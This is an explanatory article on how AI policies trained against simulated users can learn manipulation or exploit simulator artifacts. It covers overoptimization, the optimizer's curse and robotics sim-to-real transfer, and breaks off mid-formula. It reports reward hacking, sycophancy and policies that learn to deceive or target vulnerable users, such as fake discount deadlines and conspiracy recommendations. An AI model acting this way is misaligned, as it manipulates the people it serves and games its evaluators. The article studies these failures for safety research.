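# When AI policies exploit flaws in simulated users instead of real human susceptibilities

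## Simulated users and the two ways they mislead

A user simulator is a program that stands in for a person using an AI system. Given a chatbot's message or a shopping site's product page, it produces the reply, click or rating that a real user might give. Developers use simulators to train and test AI systems cheaply. Researchers also use them to study manipulation, by training a system on simulated users and checking whether it learns harmful ways of influencing them.

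Manipulation is narrower than influence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat it as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives the person reasons and evidence and leaves them free to weigh both.

A system may learn to exploit a flaw in simulated users that no human shares. Simulated users may also lack a weakness that humans have, which can make a dangerous system look harmless.

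### Why feedback rewards influence

An AI system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do or say next. In a chatbot, the policy is a trained language model; in a video site's recommender, it is whatever picks the next video. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, something scores the result, and the training program adjusts the policy to make actions with high scores, called rewards, more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in similar terms. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it toward the higher-rated ones.

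An AI system's reward often comes from the user, as a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up. The system can earn more of it by serving the person better or by making the person easier to please, and the reward is the same either way. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) attributes a recommender's incentive to control its users' opinions to two causal links, one from the content to the opinions and one from the opinions to the reward. Cutting either link removes the incentive. For example, a designer could reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that shifting the real opinions earns nothing.

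*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example in which a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking them, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But exposure makes him a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. Three exposures therefore earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Whenever there are more than two steps, the policy with the highest total reward always shows Bob conspiracy theories, although Bob as he was at the start would have objected to every one of them.

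This can happen without the system wanting to manipulate anyone or understanding Bob, because training keeps whatever behavior scored well. A milder version seems to have happened in a real product in April 2025, when an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days.

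### Why researchers do not simply use people

One reason to use simulated users is that reinforcement learning commonly needs a great many interactions. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) write in *Virtual-Taobao* that interactions with real customers cost money, take days or months, and give some customers a bad experience. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started their training conversations from 128,000 different prompts. They trained in rounds, and each round needed new conversations with the latest version of the policy, because old conversations show only how users responded to an earlier version.

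The other reason is ethical. In some of those conversations, a user tempted by drugs or violence asks a chatbot for support, and the experiment tests whether the chatbot learns to encourage them. Nobody could ethically run that test on real patients. Williams and colleagues give both ethics and the cost of repeated deployment as reasons for not studying real users.

Akbulut and colleagues experimented on 10,101 people. They hold that inducing real harm in a human experiment is indefensible, citing the US national commission on research with human subjects (1979). So they measured shifts in belief and small commitments of money, and debriefed the participants afterwards.

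Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on real people by researchers at the University of Zurich. They posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, without telling anyone. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counselor. The forum's moderators filed a complaint, and the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The researchers had at least read every comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful. A reinforcement learning experiment on manipulation would be harder to defend, because its method is to try tactics on people and see which ones work.

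### Four kinds of simulated user

Simulators differ mainly in where the person's behavior comes from.

In the simplest kind of simulated user, the researcher writes the rules for the user's behavior by hand. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave each user three probabilities, for clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. Their "strong left" user starts at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The only rule for changing these numbers is that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from their own. The policy made 30 recommendations per user, and it learned to show users some articles they would dislike early on, which led to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the rule from research on polarization but call their model greatly simplified. Anyone can read a simulator like this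 and see exactly why the policy behaved as it did. The strategy would not work on real readers, though, if opposing articles didn't polarize them in this way.

A second approach fits a statistical model to records of what people did. Virtual Taobao, the simulator that Shi and colleagues built for the Chinese shopping site Taobao, draws on hundreds of millions of customer records. One part generates customers, each with a search request. Another generates each customer's response to the page of results, which is to buy something, turn the page or leave. During training, a second network classifies interactions as simulated or recorded, and the simulator is adjusted to make the two harder to tell apart. Designers don't have to guess at rules of behavior, but the records only cover customers using the search engine Taobao had at the time. Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator behaved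 less like the real site when they gave it a search policy very different from the old one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply a fitted user model specifically to manipulation. They propose learning from past clicks how users' preferences change, then predicting, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift them. They could not check these predictions against real users because nobody can observe their preferences directly. They tested the method on simulated users instead, and say that the results may not carry over to real ones.

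Conversation is harder to reduce to a rule or a table of clicks, so language models now simulate the users. The usual method is to tell an ordinary assistant model to play a user. Williams and colleagues mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The instructions described a person and a situation, and the model gave the feedback that such a person might give to the chatbot's message. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means, and it learned to single them out even when they made up only 2% of the population. The method is quick and very flexible, since adding a new kind of person takes one more paragraph of instructions, but the model may not respond as such a person would. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), which had language models play users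 with conditions such as psychosis, describes these simulated users as approximations and does not present them as calibrated copies of real patients.

Assistant models are trained extensively to be helpful and clear, and people asking for help are often neither. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a language model, UserLM-8b, to play the user, starting from 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. An assistant trained on such data learns to predict the assistant's reply from what the user wrote. UserLM-8b instead receives a short summary of what the user wants, along with the conversation so far, and learns to predict what the user typed next and when the user left. A model of this kind sounds more like a person but tends to stray from its task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues,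 2026) reports that UserLM-8b's successor, UserLM-2.0, reduces this weakness but does not eliminate it.

### When the simulator and people disagree

With any kind of simulator, a manipulative strategy can work on both the simulator and people, on only one of them, or on neither.

| | Works on people | Fails on people |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on the simulator** | Real manipulation, found | False alarm |
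| **Fails on the simulator** | False reassurance | Harmless strategy, set aside |

Suppose a gym trains a chatbot to talk customers out of canceling their memberships. The chatbot gets a reward of 1 if the customer stays and 0 if the customer leaves, and it practices on a language model that plays the customers.

Suppose a policy learns to falsely claim that a special discount runs out in ten minutes. The simulated customers hurry to accept, and so do many real ones. The simulation reveals real manipulation because it reproduces people's susceptibility to time pressure. A susceptibility is a real tendency of some or all people that a policy can exploit to change what they do, believe or rate highly.

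Now suppose the chatbot learns to end its messages with the line "The customer thinks it over and decides to stay." The language model playing the customer continues the script and writes that it will stay. A real customer would find the line odd and cancel. A researcher who looks only at the simulation would report that the chatbot is almost irresistible to people. This is a false alarm, a simulated finding of manipulation that depends on an artifact, which is a response of the simulator that a policy can exploit and that real people do not share.

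The opposite error is false reassurance, which occurs when a simulated user lacks a susceptibility that real people have. The chatbot might meet every request to cancel with one more polite question, for forty minutes. Many real customers would give up and keep paying. The simulated customer never gets tired and has nothing else to do, so it cancels at the fortieth question as readily as at the first. The strategy earns no reward, so training discards it, and the researcher reports that the chatbot learned no manipulation.

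In the remaining cell, the chatbot claims that the law forbids canceling a gym membership on a Tuesday. Neither the simulated customers nor the real ones believe it, so the simulation correctly predicts that the claim won't work.

A false alarm is easier to catch than false reassurance. Someone can read the transcript, suspect that the odd line about the customer deciding to stay is an artifact, and try it on a few volunteers. False reassurance is harder to notice because the strategy that would have worked on people never appears in the results.

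There is some evidence for both errors. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models with people in an online forum who had stated whether a reply changed their view. The models gave too much weight to surface formatting, which could cause false alarms, and too little to emotional appeals, which could cause false reassurance. The study asked models to judge existing arguments and did not train anything to exploit these differences. *LOGIGEN* (2026) did train an agent, but on ordinary tasks rather than manipulation. The agent kept scoring well with the simulated user it had trained on, while its performance with a different simulated user got worse.

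The table uses yes or no for something that is usually a matter of degree. A strategy can work on real people while the simulation exaggerates or understates its effect. Suppose half of the gym's customers stay when the chatbot does nothing special, both in the simulation and in reality. Flattery might raise that to 90% of simulated customers but only 60% of real ones. The researcher would then have found a real susceptibility but overstated its effect fourfold. An appeal to guilt might raise the share from 50% to 52% of simulated customers and from 50% to 65% of real ones. A researcher who ranked strategies by their simulated effect would worry about flattery and ignore guilt, even though guilt has the larger effect on real customers.

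Mixed results like this are probably common. The forum comparison found that models and people agree on the strongest cues to a persuasive argument but disagree on the finer ones. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which did not study manipulation, found that simulated users overstated a customer-service agent's real ability. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real users and on 82.4% to 84.4% when leading language models played the users.

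The column for people is also a simplification, because people differ. Akbulut and colleagues found that the effects of the model they tested varied across the United States, Britain and India, and across questions of health, finance and public policy. A trick that works on one gym customer in fifty belongs in the "works on people" column for that customer, but a simulator that plays only typical customers will miss it.

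## How optimization finds the errors in a user model

### Why the winner disappoints

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead a researcher who uses it to pick a winner. Suppose the gym tries 100 messages on its simulated customers and keeps the one that scores highest. The simulated score S of a message, or of any policy, is the sum of its true score T and an error E:

S = T + E

The true score is the effect on real customers, and the error is the simulated effect minus the true effect. For the gym's flattery, the simulated effect was 40 percentage points and the true effect was 10, so the error was +30. For the appeal to guilt, the simulated effect was 2 points and the true effect was 15, so the error was −13.

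Picking the highest S favors policies with a high T, which is what the researcher wants, but it also favors policies with a high E. The winner usually has some of both, so its error is positive on average, even if the errors of all 100 messages average zero. This happens only because the error varies between policies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing by a proxy that overstates every output by the same amount does no harm, because the proxy still ranks the outputs correctly.

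*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The shortfall is largest when the options' true values are similar. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected shortfall of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error for a choice among three equally good options. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54. At three standard deviations apart it is only 0.07, because the best option is then chosen 98% of the time.

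Robotics has a counterpart called simulation optimization bias. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) trains a robot's controller in a simulator with randomly drawn physical settings, such as masses and friction. Training looks for the controller with the best average score over n draws. The bias is the expected value of that best score, minus the best average score any single controller could get over the full range of settings. It is never negative, because a fixed controller scores its true value on average, while training picks whichever controller the draws happen to favor. The bias shrinks as n grows. That guarantee assumes that the real robot's settings come from the same range as the simulated ones, and the equivalent assumption for a simulated person is a strong one.

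### A worked example

Suppose the true effects of the gym's possible messages are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The simulator's errors are independent of the true effects and also normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variances add, so the simulated effects have a variance of 4 + 25 = 29 and a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the message that scores highest of 100 in the simulator appears to have an effect of about 13.5 points.

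How much of that is real? If a message has a simulated effect s and a true effect t, its error must be s − t. The likeliest split is the one that minimizes

t²/4 + (s − t)²/25

because small deviations are more probable than large ones, and each is measured against its own variance. The minimum is where t/4 = (s − t)/25, which gives t = 4s/29. With normal distributions the likeliest value is also the average, so the expected true effect is 4/29 of the simulated one, or about 14%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general form of this shrinkage factor, which is the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the two variances. The winner among 100 messages truly has an effect of 13.5 × 4/29, or about 1.9 points.

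| Messages tried | Simulated effect of the winner | True effect of the winner | Best true effect among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.7 | 2.9 | 7.7 |

Expanding the search from 100 messages to 10,000 raises the winner's simulated effect by about 7 points but its true effect by only 1. The larger search finds a more manipulative message, but a researcher who reported the simulated effect would overstate the true effect by 18 points instead of 12.

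Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand. Here that means multiplying every simulated effect by 4/29. To calculate that factor, the researcher has to know that the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, and can learn this only by comparing the simulator with people.

### Noise and systematic error

The 5 points could come from different places, and whether more simulation helps depends on which.

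The errors could be noise. If about half of the simulated customers stay, a share measured on 100 of them has a standard error of 5 points. So the example could describe a perfect simulator run on too few customers per message. Running each message on 10,000 simulated customers would reduce the standard error to half a point and raise the shrinkage factor to 4/4.25, or 94%. The best of 100 messages would then appear to have an effect of 5.2 points, and its true effect would be 4.9 points.

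The simulator's errors could also be systematic. If the language model playing the customers overreacts to flattery, 10,000 runs will repeat that error and give the researcher a precise but wrong answer. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (Xie, Nelson and Barton, 2020) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in simulations generally. More runs reduce the uncertainty from the simulation's own randomness, but reducing uncertainty about the inputs, which come from real-world data, requires more of that data. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that too many simulated survey answers can even make matters worse, because they produce a narrow confidence interval around the simulator's average that may exclude the human average.

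Checking the model's accuracy on fresh data doesn't rule this out either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case with a single setting that ranges from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily until the setting is near 1, then drops to zero. An analyst with unlimited data from every part of the range fits a straight line. If the outcome peaks at 100 points when the setting is 0.99, the paper's formulas give a typical error of less than 6 points across the whole range. But the line keeps rising, so an optimizer chooses 1, where the line predicts 99.5 points and the true outcome is zero. Checking the line against a second one fitted to separate data would not help, because the second line is wrong in the same place.

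They then tried a realistic case, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built an artificial dataset in which no assignment could do better than chance. The usual method, which fits a model of employment and scores the optimized assignment with a fitted model, produced estimated gains of around 60%. They identified 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimized decisions from data, and 53 of them evaluated the result with a model this way.

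### Where the data run out

Systematic errors are likely to be largest where the fitting data are sparse or missing. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They studied programs that learn to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. Such a program estimates the value of each possible action, including actions that the records rarely or never include. Almost nothing constrains the estimates for those actions, so they may be much too high or much too low. The program then picks the action with the highest estimate, which leads it to actions whose value it has overestimated.

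In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues gave a program a million recorded steps from an expert controller of a simulated hopping robot. The program could have done well by copying the expert, but it soon chose actions the expert never took because it estimated their value as higher, and it failed to learn the task. In another experiment, two programs learned from identical data, but only one was collecting it. The other did much worse. The program collecting the data could try an action it had overrated, get a poor result and correct its estimate.

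A user model fitted to past conversations is in the same position as the program with the fixed records. Suppose the gym's old staff always sent between one and three messages to a customer who wanted to cancel, and each extra message persuaded a few more people to stay. The fitted model may predict that fifty messages would keep nearly everyone, and nothing in the records contradicts this because nobody ever sent fifty. Training a policy on this model will push the policy toward fifty messages, even though the model is quite accurate for the numbers of messages the staff used to send.

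### Rare, very large errors

The worked example assumed normal errors, which are almost never very large. Suppose instead that one message in 1,000 also contains a phrase that adds 40 points to the simulated effect and nothing to the true one, like the line about the customer deciding to stay. A search of 100 messages has about a 10% chance of including such a message. A search of 10,000 will include about ten, and one of them will almost certainly score highest. The winner's expected true effect is then about 1.1 points, down from 1.7 in the smaller search, and its simulated effect is more exaggerated. Testing on more simulated customers would not help, because the phrase works on all of them.

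Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, letting the optimizer move further from its starting behavior can raise the true value without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no better than it was at the start, because a very high score then nearly always comes from one enormous error rather than from a good policy with a moderate error.

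Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate a response. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But the researchers doubt that the errors are independent of the true value in practice, and they did not test models that hold a conversation.

### What happens as optimization increases

A reward model is roughly the simplest kind of user simulator, since it produces only a rating. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats exploiting a reward model and exploiting a simulator as the same problem. Most measurements of how simulated scores diverge from true scores come from reward models.

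Gao and colleagues made the first careful ones, in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy models, optimized a chatbot against a proxy, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimization. In best-of-n sampling, where the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the gain in gold score followed the formula

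d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

They attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. Ordinary noise could not explain the fall, because the true score keeps rising when errors are independent and normal, as in the table above. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem. The experiment ignores any difference between the gold model and actual people, so it probably understates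 how far a proxy can differ from them.

Later work shows that the curve doesn't always have this shape. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four possibilities: the true score may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the beginning. It may also hardly move, as in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In a user simulation, the same pattern would be a pure false alarm, because the policy would be exploiting the simulated user without finding a real human susceptibility.

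A more accurate proxy generally withstands more optimization. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports stronger overoptimization with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of comparisons than with one that agreed on 85.7%. But overall accuracy is only a rough guide. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that the standard accuracy measure treats every disagreement with the truth as harmful, even though errors vary considerably in how they affect optimization. For example, an error about messages that the policy would never send hardly matters.

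Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. The attainable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks overoptimization. They checked the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people, and the formula fitted well. The returns to data are small. By the bare formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the attainable gain by only about 40%.

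All of these experiments used a model as the ground truth. They show how a proxy diverges from a known target, but their measurements can't be used to estimate the gap between simulated and real customers. The same pattern does appear with simulated users, as in *LOGIGEN*.

### Weaknesses that no search will find

A strong optimizer will tend to find positive errors, where the simulator is more susceptible than real people, because exploiting them raises its score. It will not find negative errors, where the simulator lacks a weakness that real people have, such as the tiredness that the gym's forty polite questions exploit. If the questions have a true effect of 15 points, they still score zero in the simulator, an error of −15, and a longer search won't change that score.

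Milder versions of this happen even when the errors are random. In the worked example, the most manipulative of the 100 messages has a true effect of about 5 points. The simulator would have to overestimate that effect by at least 8.5 points for the message to match the typical winner's 13.5, which happens less than one time in twenty. About one time in six, the simulator underestimates the effect so much that the message appears to drive customers away.

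Testing the winning strategies on people corrects only the simulator's overestimates. Some winners will work, as did certain adversaries that researchers trained on models of human choice. Others will fail and reveal an artifact, and the researcher can add those failures to the data and refit the simulator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the one before. But the forty questions never win in the simulator, so nobody tries them on a customer, and the refitted simulator still misses their effect. To find such a weakness, a researcher has to include some low-scoring strategies in the tests on people.

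### Would a weaker optimizer be safer?

Gentler optimization helps against rare, very large errors in the simulator. A researcher can try fewer strategies, stop the training early or penalize the policy for straying from its original behavior. For example, a search of ten messages has only a 1% chance of including the phrase that adds 40 points.

Limiting optimization helps less against ordinary errors than one might expect. The winner among ten messages in the table has a smaller simulated effect than the winner among 10,000, but 4/29 of that effect is real in both cases. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on distance from the original policy acted much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance.

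Weak optimization reduces false alarms, but it also misses real susceptibilities, which is the larger problem. If one message in 1,000 exploits a serious human weakness, a search of ten messages will miss it 99% of the time, just as it misses the artifact. The researcher would report that the chatbot learned nothing harmful. That report would falsely reassure a company that then trained the chatbot on millions of real conversations, because the training would be a much stronger search, run on people who do have the weakness.

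It is also hard to know how weak the search must be. Khalaf and colleagues give a method for finding the point where the true score peaks, but it needs a sample of true scores. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit that depends on the number of human comparisons used to build the proxy. To apply either approach to a simulated customer, a researcher would have to collect data from real customers. A researcher who can do that could instead search hard and use the real customers to check the results.

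## What robotics learned about policies that exploit simulators

Roboticists have trained policies in simulation and tested them on real robots since the 1990s. Robots are slow and break down, but anyone who has one can run a policy on it and see how it performs. Roboticists can therefore measure the reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the world. According to the workshop report *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), this gap causes some of the faults that appear in the field after extensive simulation, and also produces faults in simulation that are unlikely to occur in the field.

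### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested how well behavior developed in simulation carries over to a real robot. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) calls their work arguably the first such transfer. The robot was a Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. Jakobi and his colleagues measured how its motors and sensors behaved and fitted a simulator to the measurements. They then used a genetic algorithm to optimize policies in the simulator. The algorithm scores a population of policies, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats. The policies, which roboticists call controllers, were small neural networks. One task was to cover ground without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive toward a lamp.

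Real sensors are noisy, so the same wall at the same distance gives a slightly different reading each time. Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers in a simulator at three noise levels: none, the level they had measured on the robot, and twice that level. They did five runs for each task at each noise level, loaded the 30 resulting controllers onto the robot, and scored out of ten how closely the robot's behavior matched the simulation.

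| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these scores by eye, and each average covers only five controllers, so the individual failures are more informative. One controller that evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees in simulation, which took it around the arena indefinitely with a high score. Its blindness on one side didn't matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it left its circuit and hit things.

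Another controller, evolved with double noise, used two light sensors, one on each side, to find the lamp. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were barely lit, and their readings were too low to drive it forward. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough for the robot to advance. The real sensors were less noisy, and the real robot jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its match score was 2, the lowest of the 30.

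A policy can exploit noise that is present in every trial, just as it can exploit the simulator's other features. This includes the extra noise that roboticists had suggested as a safety margin because they thought it would blur the simulator's mistakes.

### Minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, turned this failure into a method. A simulator can be wrong about almost everything, provided that the controller depends only on the parts that are right. The method has three steps:

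1. Choose a "base set" of real interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is sufficient for the task, and model those. Everything else in the simulation is an "implementation aspect", which is there only because the program needs some value to run.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller relying on it will fail some of the trials.
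3. Vary the base set from trial to trial too, but only slightly, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

A controller's score is its average over several trials. If an implementation aspect varies between trials, a controller that exploits it does well only when the aspect suits it, so a controller that ignores the aspect will score higher. Varying a simulator's flaw between trials turns it from a systematic error into noise that averages out. Variation within trials isn't enough, because the doubled sensor noise fluctuated within each trial, but its level was always the same, so the light-seeking controller could rely on it.

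Jakobi tested the method on a T-shaped maze, in which a Khepera robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on one side, and has to turn toward that side at the junction. The simulation used two straight corridors in place of a junction. The simulated robot drove down the first until the program moved it to the middle of the second and rotated it ninety degrees. The wall ahead and the open space on either side were then much like those at a real junction, but there was a wall behind the robot where a real junction has an opening. Jakobi therefore treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, making them as high as possible in some trials, low in others, and random in others. The corridt widths, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section also varied between trials. To vary the base set, the program slightly altered the sensors' response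 in each trial and made the robot veer slightly when it should have gone straight.

The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Evolving a controller in it took about four hours of computing, while doing so on a real robot would have taken 17 months of continuous running. Jakobi then ran one evolved controller 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it turned the right way every time. The narrowest maze was 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm.

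This method needs no trials on the robot during training, but it does need someone who knows the robot well enough to say which interactions the simulator gets roughly right and how wrong they might be. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that Jakobi gave no general procedure for deciding what to vary and how. In their view, the method often takes a lot of experimenting and is hard to apply to a walking robot. With too much variation, no controller learns the task.

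Jakobi also acknowledged that a minimal simulation rules out any behavior that depends on a real feature the designer left out. This hardly matters to an engineer who needs one controller that works, but it would falsely reassure a researcher who wants to know whether any manipulative strategy would work.

### Domain randomization

Twenty years later, deep learning researchers made random variation a standard technique under the name domain randomization. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi's hypothesis.

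In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the technique to vision. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using crude computer-generated pictures of the scene. Each picture had random colors or patterns on every surface, random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world might be another variation to the network. On 480 webcam photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated pictures. This was still accurate enough for a robot arm to pick up objects using the network's estimates.

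Tobin and colleagues used no photographs of the real table or objects in training. Most of their experiments started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, but starting from scratch worked as well in most cases. They still needed to know the size and shape of the objects and roughly where the camera would stand. Applications that involve physics usually need more information about the real system. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the normal first step as calibrating the simulator against the real system, so that the range of randomized values includes the real ones. OpenAI did this for a robot hand that turned objects in its fingers. In later work, which got a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI widened the ranges automatically as the policy improved.

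Even randomizing over a wide range may not be enough. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomizing the physics failed until the researchers improved their model of its motors. They then randomized only what was still uncertain. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a simulator's physics can be wrong because its settings are off or because it lacks a mechanism. Randomization helps with wrong settings, but no range of friction values will make a rigid simulated leg bend. Similarly, making a simulated customer's replies more random would not make the customer tire of polite questions.

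### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux took a different approach. They accepted that their simulator was wrong in places and had the optimizer learn where.

The main example is a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determine its gait, and its score is the distance it covers in ten seconds. The gait was first optimized in simulation alone. Over ten runs, the winning gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot. The simulator modeled foot slippage poorly, so gaits that depended on slipping did not transfer to the robot.

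Because the gait has only two settings, Mouret and colleagues could map nearly all the possibilities, with 5,500 trials on the robot and another 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator's map had four high-scoring peaks, but the robot's seemed to have only one important peak. The high-scoring areas of the two maps overlapped in one small zone, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality.

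The "transferability approach" is designed to find such a zone without thousands of robot trials. The optimizer tries to maximize the distance covered in simulation and, at the same time, minimize the disparity between the robot's simulated path and its real one. Measuring the disparity takes a trial on the robot, so for most gaits the optimizer relies on estimates from a statistical model, called a surrogate. The surrogate describes each gait by its simulated distance, average body height and final heading. It estimates a new gait's disparity by averaging the disparities already measured, weighted toward the most similar gaits.

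A population of 40 gaits evolves for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the researchers pick the gait that differs most from the others, test it on the robot, and add the result to the surrogate, for a total of about ten robot trials. At the end, they choose the gait with the best simulated score from those the surrogate predicts will transfer well enough.

To estimate real performance directly from the ten trials, a model would have to learn the physics of walking from a few examples. Recognizing a bad simulation can be much simpler. For instance, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height is enough to flag those gaits.

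The chosen gaits covered about the same distance on the robot as in the simulator. On average, they went farther than gaits from any alternative Mouret and colleagues tried, including optimizing on the robot itself with 20 trials and estimating real distance with a surrogate. The best possible gaits went farther still, about 1,500 mm. A second experiment, with a wheeled robot in a maze like Jakobi's, gave similar results.

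The approach requires access to the real system while the optimizer is running. Researchers must be able to try candidates that may well fail and record the outcomes in enough detail to compare them with the simulation. For the walking robot, they recorded the outcomes with a motion-capture system.

The ten trials do little to reveal gaits that the simulator underestimates, because the candidates come from a population that the optimizer has already selected for simulated distance and expected transfer. A gait that would walk well in reality but falls over in the simulator does badly on both objectives, so it is unlikely to get a trial.

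### Robots that slid along walls

Another approach is to measure how well a simulator predicts reality across a set of policies. Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) for Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used for a public competition that year. A simulated robot in Habitat receives camera images and has to reach a given point in an unfamiliar room.

Researchers scanned a real laboratory room in 3D and loaded the copy into the Habitat simulator. Nine policies each attempted five routes in each of three obstacle arrangements, three times per route, in both the real room and the copy. This produced 405 runs on a real robot, which took 40.5 hours, and 405 in simulation.

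They summarized the comparison with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies, the coefficient is

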